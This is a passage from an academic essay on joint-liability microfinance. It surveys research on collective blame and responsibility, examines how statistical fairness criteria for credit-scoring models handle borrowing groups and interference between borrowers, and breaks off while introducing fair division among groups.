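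## Whether people judge responsibility collectively

Payment records seldom show whom people blame for a default. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied blame more directly, by asking people about imagined offences and by searching ethnographies (anthropologists' accounts of how a society lives) for rules about who answers for a killing. Their work is relevant to the first premise of the argument against the usual methods, that some communities assign responsibility and desert to groups. There is good evidence that people make groups bear burdens for their members, but much less evidence that they think the whole group is to blame.

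### How much intent matters

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine. In one story a man takes someone else's bag, on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. In others he hits someone, poisons a well or eats a forbidden food. Participants rated how bad the act was, what punishment the man deserved and how the act would affect his reputation.

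Across the ten societies, bad intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by 5. For example, if half the listeners would condemn an accident, about 83 percent would condemn the same act done on purpose. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning a well, but only 1.5 for eating forbidden food. Intent made no significant overall difference among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. But people on Yasawa were still more lenient towards a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket to put out a fire.

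*Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) tries to explain these differences by kinship intensity, meaning how far people organise their lives around relatives, for example by marrying cousins or owning land as a clan. The researchers scored each society on kinship intensity, then reanalysed the answers of 321 of the participants. In a society with average kinship intensity, people judged deliberate physical harm 0.81 standard deviations more harshly than accidental harm. Where kinship intensity was one standard deviation higher, the gap was 0.51. For theft, it fell from 0.94 to 0.41. Across all four kinds of story, the gap shrank by 0.30 for each standard deviation of kinship intensity (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39).

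With physical harm, the gap was smaller in kin-based societies because people there judged accidents more harshly, while they judged deliberate harm about the same as people elsewhere. Curtin and colleagues suggest that ignoring intent can keep the peace by giving clans less to fight about. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, the clans may agree on what happened but not on whether he meant it, and there may be no neutral party to settle the question.

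Ten societies are a small sample for testing this idea, because each supplies only one kinship score. Two societies with very strong kinship also differed greatly, with a gap between deliberate and accidental harm of 0.08 standard deviations on Yasawa and 0.85 among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. Curtin and colleagues registered their hypothesis only after some preliminary analysis of the data, and they accept that a correlation cannot establish causation.

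### Strict liability and collective guilt

Under strict liability, a person answers for a harm whether or not she intended it. Among the Suku of the Congo, a killing called for a payment of two slaves, even if it was an accident. Curtin and colleagues looked for such rules in ethnographies of 146 societies and found enough information to classify 38. Sixteen clearly had strict liability, ten were intermediate and twelve did not have it. Three-quarters of the cases concerned a death, so the sample is a weak guide to how people treat smaller losses. Strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was stronger, with the odds 1.4 times as high for each standard deviation of kinship intensity, but this estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 0.66 to 3.2).

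Barrett and colleagues told stories with one wrongdoer each and asked about him, not about his brothers or his clan. A listener who wants to punish a man for an accident is still treating the individual as the moral unit, so these results are not evidence that people in these societies blame groups.

People can ignore intent without holding a group responsible, and vice versa. An American driver is liable for speeding whether or not she meant to speed, but her relatives don't have to pay the fine. In Enga villages in Papua New Guinea, relatives and neighbours usually help an offender pay compensation, but not if he keeps offending. Barrett and Saxe (2021) describe the Enga courts in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* and take this exception as a sign that intent and character matter there in the long run.

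Curtin and colleagues searched separately for collective guilt, which they define as members of a group sharing culpability equally. Barrett and Saxe report that the team found evidence of it in 45 of the 71 societies it could classify, or 63 percent. Because the team could not classify the other 75, the share among all 146 could be from 31 to 82 percent. One likely example is the Nivkh of eastern Siberia. If someone killed a member of a Nivkh clan, even by accident, the victim's closest clansman had to kill the killer or, failing that, another male of the killer's clan.

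This is the most direct support for the premise, but an ethnographer can more easily see whom avengers kill than whom they blame. A Nivkh avenger might have thought every man in the other clan was guilty. Or he might have thought that any death would hurt the clan enough to make it restrain its members. Lenders make neighbours liable for one another for a similar reason.

People in Madagascar have said outright that a group can bear a burden when nobody is to blame. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) draws on long fieldwork in villages where people believe that incest makes crops fail and children die, even if the couple do not know they are related. When the anthropologists described a brother and sister who were separated at birth, met as adults and slept together, villagers said that the pair were not at fault but that terrible misfortune would follow. When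 incest occurs, many innocent people have to carry out expensive and dangerous rituals to repair the damage.

The same villagers distinguish accidents from deliberate harm in everyday matters. Someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket always has to replace it, but she can expect the neighbour to take her to the village assembly only if she broke it on purpose. The assembly may then order her to pay more. This evidence comes from informal conversations with a few people, so we can't tell how many villagers would agree. Still, the shared rituals don't show that they believe in shared guilt.

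### Who punishes on whose behalf

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026), in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, studied the victim's side of such disputes. They used 3,961 passages from ethnographies of 60 mostly non-industrial societies to record who punished offenders, and for whom. In 94 percent of the societies, someone other than the victim punished offenders. Of those societies, 93 percent had people who punished on behalf of the wider community, 39 percent on behalf of relatives, and 9 percent on behalf of friends or allies.

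As Garfield and colleagues had predicted, punishment on behalf of relatives was more common where kinship was more intense. Each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity multiplied the odds that a passage described such punishment by about 1.3, though the 90 percent interval runs from 0.97 to 1.7. They had also expected victims in these societies to take more revenge themselves, but found no evidence of this.

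Standing up for a relative who was wronged is different from answering for a relative's offence. A man who avenges his brother may go after only the killer. Some of the ethnographies do describe relatives answering for an offender. Among the Tlingit of Alaska, a killing might lead to the execution of a member of the killer's clan. The aim was to stop the dispute from escalating, which doesn't require believing that the whole clan was guilty. Garfield and colleagues did not count such cases separately, so their figures don't show how often people punished one person for another's offence.

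### Penalties for a whole group

Outsiders are more willing to punish a group when its members seem to form a tight unit. *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* (Pereira and van Prooijen, 2018) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, 203 people read online about teenagers at a summer camp. Two campers, whom nobody could identify, had broken windows and stolen from a shop. Some readers learned that the campers were strangers, and others that they were friends from the same sports team. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for punishing the whole group averaged 4.20 for the strangers and 4.78 for the friends. Support for punishing a lone vandal averaged 5.57.

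The third experiment had 209 participants and concerned a student who copied part of a group assignment from a published article. Support for punishing the group averaged 4.33 if the members had been strangers and 4.78 if they were old friends and teammates. In both online experiments, the difference was a little over a third of a standard deviation. Pereira and van Prooijen report effect sizes less than half that large, which are inconsistent with the averages they report. The second experiment was a laboratory study in which an actor made a rude gesture behind the experimenter's back. The result was similar but barely statistically significant, with only 62 students.

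The experiments don't clearly show what participants thought of each member. The first experiment's measure of punishment combined paying compensation to the village with penalties such as extra chores and being woken early. A participant who thought the team should pay for the windows, but that its innocent members did not deserve to suffer, would still have raised the average. In the third experiment, every student had signed the assignment, so participants could have blamed each of them for not checking it.

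Baseball offers a clearer test. When a pitcher deliberately hits a batter with the ball, the batter's team may retaliate by hitting one of the pitcher's teammates. Cushman, Durwin and Lively (2012), in *Revenge without responsibility?*, asked 145 people outside stadiums in Boston and New York about such retaliation. Respondents evidently found a player a more acceptable target if he belonged to the pitcher's team. Of those who read about a teammate being hit, 44 percent found the retaliation morally acceptable, compared with 19 percent when the target played for an uninvolved third team.

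In a later online survey of 131 fans, 61 percent accepted the retaliation. Only 18 percent held the teammate morally responsible for the original injury, while 92 percent held the pitcher responsible. So at least 43 percent of the fans accepted retaliation against a teammate they did not hold responsible.

Baseball players know the custom and choose to play, so a fan may think that the teammate accepted the risk. Fans also preferred to see the culprit hit. In another of the surveys, 70 percent accepted retaliation against the pitcher himself, compared with 39 percent for a teammate. Support for a collective penalty is therefore not enough to infer a belief in collective guilt, though the Nivkh or others may still hold that belief. The four neighbours who each pay 150 are in much the same position as the teammate, because they too are penalised for something another member did, under a rule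 they knew about.

### When people act together

Punishing a group for what one member did is different from punishing people who did wrong together. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, gave 1,002 Americans stories about harm done by one person or by several. In one story, a woman notices that her friend's climbing harness is faulty, straps her in anyway and lets her fall to her death. In another version, three people do this together. Participants said how much punishment a given character deserved.

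Participants were more lenient towards someone who had acted with others. When the killing was deliberate, the odds of a harsher rating were about 1.8 times as high for someone who acted alone as for someone who acted in a group. When it was accidental, they were about 1.5 times as high. When an attempt to kill failed, acting together made no difference. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people divide up responsibility for causing the harm, but not for intending it. In later experiments, they found that acting together made much less difference to punishment for offences without a victim, such as desecrating a grave.

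The philosopher Michael Zimmerman would say that everyone who helps push a boulder off a cliff is fully responsible. These participants seem to agree with him about failed attempts but not about deaths. Earlier research was mixed. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study of court records in which judges gave lone offenders harsher sentences than group offenders for the same crime, but a follow-up experiment on imaginary robberies did not confirm the pattern.

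People may also behave worse when they share responsibility. In *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, El Zein, Seikus and colleagues (2020) had 150 people divide points between themselves and someone else. Participants offered slightly less when the final offer would be the average of three people's choices than when they decided alone. The researchers suggest that sharing responsibility protects people from blame, but acknowledge that their design can't establish why participants offered less.

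We can't infer much from this about a borrower who gambled in secret, since her partners did not act with her. But if the group decided together to default, Americans like those in the harness study might blame each member somewhat less than a lone defaulter. A community that holds a group fully answerable might not be so lenient.

### Individualist and collectivist cultures

Barrett and Saxe accept that cultures differ but argue against ranking them on a single scale. They argue that how much people consider intent depends largely on who did the harm, what kind of harm it was and why someone is judging it. The same person may think collectively about her family and individually about her colleagues. If they are right, a fairness rule should not be based on labelling Los Angeles individualist and Yasawa collectivist.

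The data from the ten societies partly support Barrett and Saxe. In Barrett and colleagues' analysis, the importance of intent varied about as much between kinds of offence (a variance of 0.25) as between societies (0.26). Barrett and Saxe also cite a figure more than twice as large as either, but it reflects how harshly each society judges each offence overall, so it is not evidence about intent. Both culture and context seem to matter.

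On average, only about 32 people in each society heard the story about the bag, and about half of them heard a version with bad intent. Village samples of that size are also too small to characterise a whole culture, let alone predict how its members would treat a defaulting borrower.

Collective liability is common in Western countries too. In American law, a company can be liable for an accident that none of its employees intended or could have foreseen. Barrett and Saxe describe a study in which American students thought a truck driver who hit a cyclist should bear more liability if the trip was for business. In 2014, after a few supporters of the Dutch football club Ajax threw fireworks onto the pitch and damaged the stadium, the authorities fined the club €70,000. The authorities also banned all Ajax supporters from matches against the same opponent for three years, Pereira and van Prooijen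 report.

Few people would call the Netherlands a collectivist country because of the Ajax ban, and it would be just as hasty to conclude from a Fijian village's view of accidental harm that its savings club blames every member for a default.

### Asking borrowers who should pay

The experiments concern injuries, theft, cheating and unfair offers rather than unpaid debts, and most participants were judging strangers. To test the premise, researchers would need to ask people who borrow and save in groups about groups like their own. In a survey, they could describe the five neighbours and ask separately who should pay and who did wrong.

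The story should give each neighbour an individual loan, so that nobody says the four should pay merely because they signed for one another, and it should vary the reason for the default. Four views that members might hold would then lead to different answers:

| What members believe | Should the four pay if she fell ill? | Should they pay if she gambled? | Is the group to blame for the gambling? |
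|---|---|---|---|
| People owe only what they signed for | No | No | No |
| Neighbours should pool bad luck | Yes | No | No |
| A member's debt is the group's debt | Yes | Yes | No |
| A member's guilt is the group's guilt | Not on this ground, as nobody is guilty | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row involves collective blame, though the third is enough to make the group the unit that owes the money. Interviewers would need to be independent of the lender and speak to each person privately, since a borrower may say what she thinks the lender or her partners want to hear. They should also interview people who turned down group loans.

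Testing whether people judge desert collectively would take a further question. Suppose the other four members have covered the gambler's debt and the lender has lost nothing. If members still thought that all five deserved worse terms next year, and did not just expect the lender to impose them, they would be treating desert as something the group shares.

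## Statistical fairness criteria applied to borrowing groups

If a community treats a member's debt as the group's debt, a lender who wants a scoring model to respect this would probably start with the fairness criteria that computer scientists already use. Most of these compare how a model treats people of different sexes or ethnicities. They use only a recorded attribute of each applicant, the lender's decision, and whether the applicant repaid, so they don't account for who borrowed with whom.

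### The main criteria

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for individual loans.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 80 |
| Receive approval | 54 | 67 |
| Would repay and receive approval | 48 | 64 |

Let *A* be an applicant's sex, with *Ŷ* = 1 if the lender approves the loan and *Y* = 1 if the applicant repays it, or would have. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve women and men at the same rate:

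Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = woman) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = man).

This lender violates it by approving 54 percent of the women and 67 percent of the men. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who would repay:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = woman) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = man).

The lender satisfies this criterion because it approves 48 of 60 such women and 64 of 80 such men, or 80 percent of each group.

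Calibration concerns the score *S*, the model's estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay. For every score *s* and for both sexes,

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A*) = *s*.

So 80 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men with a score of 0.8 should repay. A coarser check is whether approved women and approved men repay at the same rate. Here, 89 percent of the approved women repay, compared with 96 percent of the approved men. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) set out versions of all these criteria for lenders in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* and note that some fairness definitions are mathematically incompatible, so a lender may have to choose among them.

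Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires the lender to treat similar applicants similarly. If *m*(*x*) is the chance that the lender approves applicant *x*, and *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for lending, then for every pair

|*m*(*x*) − *m*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

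### What counts as a group

Researchers call demographic parity, equal opportunity and calibration group fairness criteria, but the groups are statistical categories, and every number in the table is a count of individuals. If the 200 applicants had signed up in forty borrowing groups of five, we could reshuffle them into forty different groups without changing any of the rates, as long as each person's decision and outcome stayed the same. The criteria therefore can't capture anything that depends on who is liable for whom.

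Shared liability can also make statistical tests of fairness unreliable. Hurlin and colleagues test for unfairness with a chi-squared test, which treats applicants as independent observations. If 200 women and 200 men applied separately, a gap of 13 points in approval rates would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If they applied in single-sex groups of five, and the lender approved or rejected each group as a whole, there would be only 40 independent decisions for each sex, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 23 percent of the time.

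### The moral concern behind the criteria

Reuben Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* gives good reason to think that a lender can choose between individual and group fairness without choosing between the individual and the group as the moral unit. Binns considers a college where applicants from one social group score lower on an entrance test, and the admissions panel blames this on discrimination. The panel could admit both groups at the same rate, which is a group criterion, or it could use individual fairness and count an applicant from the disadvantaged group with 1500 points as similar to another applicant with 1600. Both methods express the belief that people should not lose out through circumstances they can't control. Binns argues that when the two kinds of criteria seem to conflict, the cause is usually an unstated disagreement about what produced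 the difference in scores.

He also distinguishes individual fairness from individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should judge each case on its own circumstances. The credit cooperative in Leer came close to this when it gave a sick borrower more time. A model that satisfies individual fairness does not judge cases this way, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features.

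Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, go further and treat the group criteria as versions of one formula. Whoever sets a criterion must choose a benefit *U*, the social groups *A* to compare, and a feature *J* that determines who has an equal claim to the benefit. In its egalitarian form, the formula requires people with equal claims to receive the same benefit on average, whichever social group they belong to:

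E(*U* | *J* = *j*, *A* = 0) = E(*U* | *J* = *j*, *A* = 1).

| Criterion | Benefit | Who has an equal claim to it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval | All applicants |
| Equal opportunity | Approval | Everyone who would repay |
| Equal repayment rates among approved applicants | Repaying rather than defaulting | Everyone the lender approves |

Instead of seeking equality between social groups, a lender could maximise the average benefit of the worst-off group, give that group extra weight, or guarantee each group a minimum.

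This framework is more flexible than the standard criteria, and some of that flexibility helps with joint liability. In its simplest form, the benefit depends only on whether the lender approved the applicant and whether she repaid, so a woman who paid 120 for herself counts the same as one who paid 150, including 30 to cover a partner. But Baumann and colleagues allow more complex measures of benefit, so a lender could subtract that 30. The claims would still belong to individuals, whereas some theories of fair division treat the group itself as the claimant.

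### One borrower in two groups

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that the usual ways of evaluating a model treat each decision separately. This assumes "no interference", meaning that the decision about one person doesn't affect another person's outcome. They mention a family in which one member can't repay her loan because the lender refused a loan to another. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) uses the term conjoined fairness for cases in which we can't assess a decision about one person without knowing the decisions about others. Its main example is electoral districts, because how well a district represents a voter depends on who else lives there.

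Joint liability creates interference by design. Suppose Asha's small business has an 80 percent chance of earning enough to repay a loan. She joins four partners, and each of the five owes 120. As before, the others owe 150 each if one member can't pay and 200 each if two can't. A member whose business succeeds can pay 150 but not 200, so the group repays if at most one business fails. The lender records the same outcome for all five. Asha's partners succeed independently of one another, each with a 95 percent chance in a strong group and a 70 percent chance in a weak one.

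| | Alone | Strong group | Weak group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha's business succeeds | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Lender records that she repaid | 80% | 95% | 57% |
| Her business fails but her record shows repayment | 0% | 16% | 5% |
| Her business succeeds but her record shows default | 0% | 1% | 28% |

Asha is equally good at running her business in all three columns, but *Y* now reflects her partners' luck as well as her own. In the weak group, about one time in three, her record doesn't match how her business did.

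To apply any of the criteria, the lender must decide whether *Y* means Asha's own success or the group's repayment. Suppose three-quarters of the women like her are in weak groups and three-quarters of otherwise similar men are in strong ones. If *Y* is own success, a score of 0.8 is calibrated for both sexes. If *Y* is the recorded outcome, the same score is too high for the women, 66 percent of whom are recorded as repaying, and too low for the men, 86 percent of whom are. The lender can restore calibration by including partners in the score, which gives members of strong groups 0.95 and members of weak groups 0.57. If it then approves only scores above 0.75, it accepts a quarter of the women and three-quarters of the men, although they are all equally good at business.

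Hurlin and colleagues also describe conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among applicants who share chosen characteristics. If those characteristics include the strength of an applicant's group, the gap between men and women disappears, because the lender approves everyone in a strong group and nobody in a weak one. Whether the comparison should account for group strength depends on why the women have weaker partners. A lender who thinks that strong groups shut women out has no reason to treat the equal rates as evidence of fairness.

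Equal opportunity requires the lender to identify the people who would repay and compare how often it approves them. But if *Y* is the recorded outcome, Asha's chance of being one of those people depends on whom else the lender approves. If the lender replaces two of her weak partners with strong ones, her chance of a good record rises from 57 to 78 percent. The lender's decisions about other people can therefore change who has a claim to a loan.

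Individual fairness depends on the distance *d*. A woman in the strong group could have a business identical to that of Asha, who is in the weak group. If only the two women's own features count, the distance between them is zero, and the lender must give them the same chance of approval. If their partners also count, the distance could be as much as 0.38, the difference between their chances of a good record, and the lender could treat them very differently.

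Demographic parity doesn't use *Y*, so it avoids these difficulties, but the lender still has to decide whether to count people or applications. Suppose women submit five individual applications and five group applications, each from ten women. If the lender approves all five individuals and one of the groups, it approves 60 percent of the women's applications but only 15 of the 55 women, or 27 percent. If men submit ten individual applications and the lender approves six, it satisfies demographic parity when counting applications but not when counting people, since it has approved 60 percent of the men.

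### Making the group the row

A scoring model usually learns from a table with one row per applicant. One alternative is to give each borrowing group a single row, so that the recorded outcome belongs to the group and doesn't have to be attributed to an individual member. Kurniawan and colleagues' loan-approval model for microfinance already works this way.

In their model, a lender that approves an application of size *m* gains *m*(*r* + *e*) if the group repays and *m*(−1 + *e*) if it defaults, where *r* is the interest rate and *e* is a bonus for extending credit to more people. The model adjusts its approval policy to increase the total gain minus a penalty for missing its fairness targets on approval rates. The gains and losses grow with the size of the group, but the approval rates in the penalty give each application equal weight. A lender could therefore meet a target for women mostly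 by approving small applications, as in the example of the 55 women.

To simulate joint liability, Kurniawan and colleagues assume that at the end of the loan each member *j* holds a random amount of money *θ*ⱼ. The group repays if

Σ max(*θ*ⱼ, 0) ≥ *m*(1 + *r*),

that is, if the members together hold enough to cover everything they owe. They set *r* at 0.35, so each member owes 1.35 for every unit borrowed, and they give the members' holdings a standard deviation of 0.5. From these assumptions we can calculate how group size affects repayment:

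| Average amount each member expects to hold | 1 member | 5 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 58% | 67% | 98% |
| 1.25 | 42% | 33% | 2% |

Pooling makes it very likely that a large group will repay if its members can expect to cover their debts on average, and very unlikely if they can't.

This model captures part of how joint liability works, but it leaves out much that was important in earlier sections. In Besley and Coate's model, members may prefer to default, whereas this one assumes they hand over whatever the group needs, up to everything they have. It also gives all members of a group the same expected holdings, so the lender can't distinguish Asha from her weaker partners or work out whether she would have repaid alone.

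Kurniawan and colleagues tested the model on artificial data and on synthetic data generated from 3,182 loans on the lending site Kiva. To test fairness, they added an attribute that had no effect on repayment. The model kept approval rates fairly close across the attribute's values, and could meet a target of 40 percent for the minority value. This shows that a lender can apply a statistical criterion when each group is a single row of data. But the attribute belonged to the application as a whole, so the test can't be used to judge fairness among members, or to decide whether a group of three women and two men should count towards a target for women.

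### Making outcomes depend on everyone's loans

The other repair keeps one row per person but lets each person's outcome depend on what happens to the others. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, do this for policies such as dividing a budget for teaching among schools in New York City. They write the outcome of person *i* as

*Y*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, **z**),

where *a*ᵢ is a protected attribute such as sex and **z** lists who receives the intervention. For Asha, **z** would show which of her possible partners receive loans. Her expected outcome might then be 0.95 for one list and 0.57 for another, and there would be no need to pretend that she has a single probability of repaying.

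Their fairness rule limits what they call unfair privilege. If a person does better under **z** than she would have done with a different value of the protected attribute, the difference must be less than some limit *τ*:

E[*Y*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, **z**)] − E[*Y*ᵢ(*a*′, **z**)] < *τ*.

Within that limit, the policy-maker chooses **z** to make the total benefit as large as the budget allows.

Kusner and colleagues take each person's set of neighbours as given. When we ask how a man in a strong group would have done as a woman, the model keeps him in the same group. Even if strong groups admit men and turn women away, the comparison shows no privilege in his case. To detect it, a lender would have to add a model of how people choose partners, and those choices would probably change whenever the lender changed its rules.

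The method is also hard to apply to large groups, because it lists every combination of interventions among a person's neighbours. Four partners can receive or not receive loans in 16 ways, but the 29 other members of one of Green Bank's larger centres could do so in more than 500 million. Researchers usually simplify by assuming that only a summary of the neighbours' situation matters. *COPF* (2026), which deals with fairness in changing networks, limits interference to nearby and recent cases and summarises them with an exposure mapping. For Asha, the summary might be her number of strong partners, which has only five possible values. But *COPF* uses the mapping to handle dependence in the data, and it still estimates the effect of each case's own exposure.

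These methods are far from standard practice. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) concludes that interference probably occurs in many applications of fair machine learning, but that its own framework can't readily express it.

A causal model can also predict Asha's outcome correctly and still leave out what matters for blame. Kusner and colleagues use a single arrow for every way one person's loan might affect another's outcome. If Asha's partner defaults, the arrow is the same whether he was ill or gambled the money away.

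### What a borrower is owed

Suppose a lender promises the five neighbours a second loan if they repay the first in full. They repay it, and the lender then refuses to lend to anyone. Its approval rate is zero for both women and men, so it satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. It also satisfies individual fairness, because it treats everyone alike. Yet the five can justifiably complain that the lender broke its promise, regardless of how it treated anyone else.

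Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, take the distinction behind this complaint from Feinberg. Sometimes we can tell what a person is due only by comparing her with others, and sometimes it depends only on her own rights and deserts. Their example of injustice in the second case is a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the facts of any case. They argue that virtually all ideals of algorithmic fairness are comparative and therefore miss such injustices.

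The framework of Baumann and colleagues partly meets the criticism, because it allows people's claims to depend on what they deserve. But its egalitarian version requires only that equally deserving women and men receive the same benefit on average, so they might all receive too little. A guaranteed minimum comes closer to what Fazelpour and Lipton want, since it doesn't depend on how anyone else fares. However, the framework applies the minimum to a social group's average, so a particular borrower could still fall below it.

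Joint liability makes it harder to say what Asha herself deserves. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) distinguish a probability based on a person's own history from one based on other people's. They argue that using other people's data raises a moral problem, because a person has some claim to treatment as an individual. Looking only at Asha's past loans may not satisfy that claim, because if she took them out in groups, her record also reflects her partners' illnesses and bad harvests. It may also leave out loans she repaid to relatives or neighbours. Mitchell and colleagues note that some measures of repayment count only loans from formal institutions, and so understate how well people who borrow informally have repaid.

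The lender needs a record of Asha's own payments, including anything she paid for others, if it wants to reward her for what she did. If it wants to reward the group for repaying 600, it needs the group's record. None of the criteria determines which the lender should reward.

### Whose effort counts

Fairness criteria usually concern the lender's decision, but a rejected applicant may care more about what it would take to get a different answer. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure this as the smallest change in an applicant's features that would lead the model to approve the loan:

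*c*\*(*x*) = min cost(*δ*), subject to *h*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *τ*.

Here *x* is the applicant's current features, *δ* is the change, *h* is the model's score and *τ* is now the score needed for approval. The effort measure weights each change by its difficulty and gives fixed features, such as the purpose of the loan, weights high enough to rule out changing them. A model satisfies effort parity if rejected women and rejected men need the same effort on average.

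Fang and colleagues tested this on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. Even when the model approved women and men at nearly the same rate, rejected women needed more effort than rejected men to gain approval. All of these people had in fact received mortgages, so "rejected" means only that the model would have turned them down. Penalising this gap in effort during training reduced it by about 60 percent at the strongest setting, with little loss of accuracy. A version that allowed for knock-on effects, such as a higher income reducing an applicant's ratio of debt to income, reduced the gap by more than 90 percent but increased expected losses from default.

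Effort parity addresses a gap in the usual criteria, but it doesn't measure desert, because it counts only what an applicant would still have to do, not what she has already done. It is also comparative, so a lender can satisfy it by making approval equally difficult for women and men. Fang and colleagues say that an effort gap is not by itself evidence of unfair treatment, because applicants in one group may actually be less likely to repay.

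The study includes five plans for a rejected applicant who wants to borrow about $205,000 alone, and all five require a co-borrower. In one plan, the applicant also raises a credit score of 662 by 14 points, earns about $7,000 more, borrows about $1,900 less and slightly reduces the ratio of debt to income. The model treats the number of borrowers as a feature that the applicant can change, like income, and counts the change as the applicant's effort. But a co-borrower takes on a debt, and the measure of effort doesn't include that burden.

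The same problem is worse in Asha's weak group. Suppose the lender approves groups with at least a 75 percent chance of repaying, and hers has a 57 percent chance. Asha couldn't get the group approved alone, because even if her business were certain to succeed, the group's chance would rise to only 65 percent. If one of her partners were certain to succeed instead, it would rise to only 70 percent. The group could qualify if all four partners raised their individual chances of success from 70 to about 81 percent. To measure that effort, the lender would have to decide whether to add up the four partners' efforts, average them, or use the largest.

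Asha might find it easier to replace two of her partners with stronger ones, which would raise the group's chance to 78 percent. This may take her no more than two awkward conversations, but the two neighbours who have to leave may lose access to credit. A measure of Asha's effort alone would leave out their loss, and so would a group-level measure that counted only the remaining members.

### Stating, distinguishing and deferring to a rule

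The standard criteria can't express the neighbours' rule for splitting a shortfall, because they use only each person's attribute, decision and outcome. A model in which outcomes depend on everyone's situation can express it: if *k* of the five can pay, each of those *k* owes 600/*k*. The mathematics of individual outcomes can therefore express a collective rule about payments.

It is harder to distinguish joint liability from solidarity, or from any other rule with the same payments. If the lender's decisions and records are also the same, every criterion gives the same result under each rule, and so does a model with one row per group. A causal model could distinguish the rules if it included what happens when a member refuses to pay the extra 30, but repayment records don't contain that. The usual methods therefore fail here mainly because they lack the relevant data.

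None of the criteria gives a community's verdict any authority, but each requires someone to choose the distance *d*, the meaning of *Y*, or the feature that gives people equal claims. Binns describes proposals in which policy-makers set the distance, or a model learns it from the judgements of a panel of ethical experts. The five neighbours could fill either role instead. If they decided that illness excuses a default, the lender could be bound to treat the sick borrower as similar to one who had paid. Applying the criterion would then put their decision into effect, but the lender could apply it just as well if it ignored them and chose the distance itself.

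## Fair division when the claimants are groups

Fair-division theory studies how to share goods among people who value them differently. Usually each share goes to one person, but in a newer branch of the theory it goes to a group, such as a family, whose members use it together and may disagree about its value. Here the claimant is the group, whereas under the criteria for scoring models the claimants are individual borrowers.

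Suppose two borrowing groups of five bought a mill, a cart and a water pump together and now want to divide them. Every member can use whatever her group receives without leaving less for the others. Both groups contain the same mix of opinions about what the assets are worth:

| Members of each group | Mill | Cart | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Two women | 60 | 0 | 40 |
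| One woman | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Call the woman in the first group who has no use for the mill Meera.

### From one person's envy to a group's

When shares go to individuals, a division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. If *v*ᵢ(*A*) is the value that person *i* puts on a set of goods *A*, and *A*ᵢ is her own share, then for every other person *j*

*v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ).

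This is impossible if, for example, two people both want a single mill. Researchers therefore often settle for envy-freeness up to one good. Person *i* may envy *j*, as long as *j*'s share contains some good *g* without which she would not:

*v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ without *g*).

An allocation is envy-free up to one good if any envy one person has of another's share would disappear if we ignored some good in that share, without actually removing it. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Birmpas et al., 2022) explains how individuals can always achieve this if the value of a share is the sum of the values of its goods. They take turns, in a fixed order, picking their favourite remaining good. Whoever picks first has no reason to envy anyone. A later picker may envy an earlier one, but not if we ignore the earlier picker's first good, because after that the later picker always chooses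 before the earlier one does.

With groups, one share can get five different verdicts. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan (2016), in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting among Families*, define three ways to combine them:

| Version | A group's share passes if |
|---|---|
| Average | Its members value it, on average, at least as much as any other group's share |
| Unanimous | Every member values it at least as much as any other group's share |
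| Democratic | At least half the members do |

Suppose the first group gets the mill and the second gets the cart and the pump. In the first group, four women value the mill at 60 and the cart and pump at 40, but Meera values them at 0 and 100. The mill passes the democratic version and fails the unanimous one. It also fails the average version, by 48 to 52. In the second group, the cart and pump pass the average version by 52 to 48, but fail the democratic one because four of the five women would rather have the mill.

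All five women in the second group accept the division up to one good, because the first group would have nothing without the mill. Four members of the first group also accept it, but Meera does not, because even without the cart the second group would have a pump worth 50 to her.

*Fair Cake-Cutting among Families* (Segal-Halevi and Nitzan, 2015) points out that averaging makes sense only if the members' values are on a common scale, such as money. In that case the more satisfied members could compensate the others. If the second group paid 10 to the first, and each of Meera's four partners gave her 10, all five would end up with 50. This assumes the women have cash to spare, which borrowers often don't.

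### When a division can satisfy everyone

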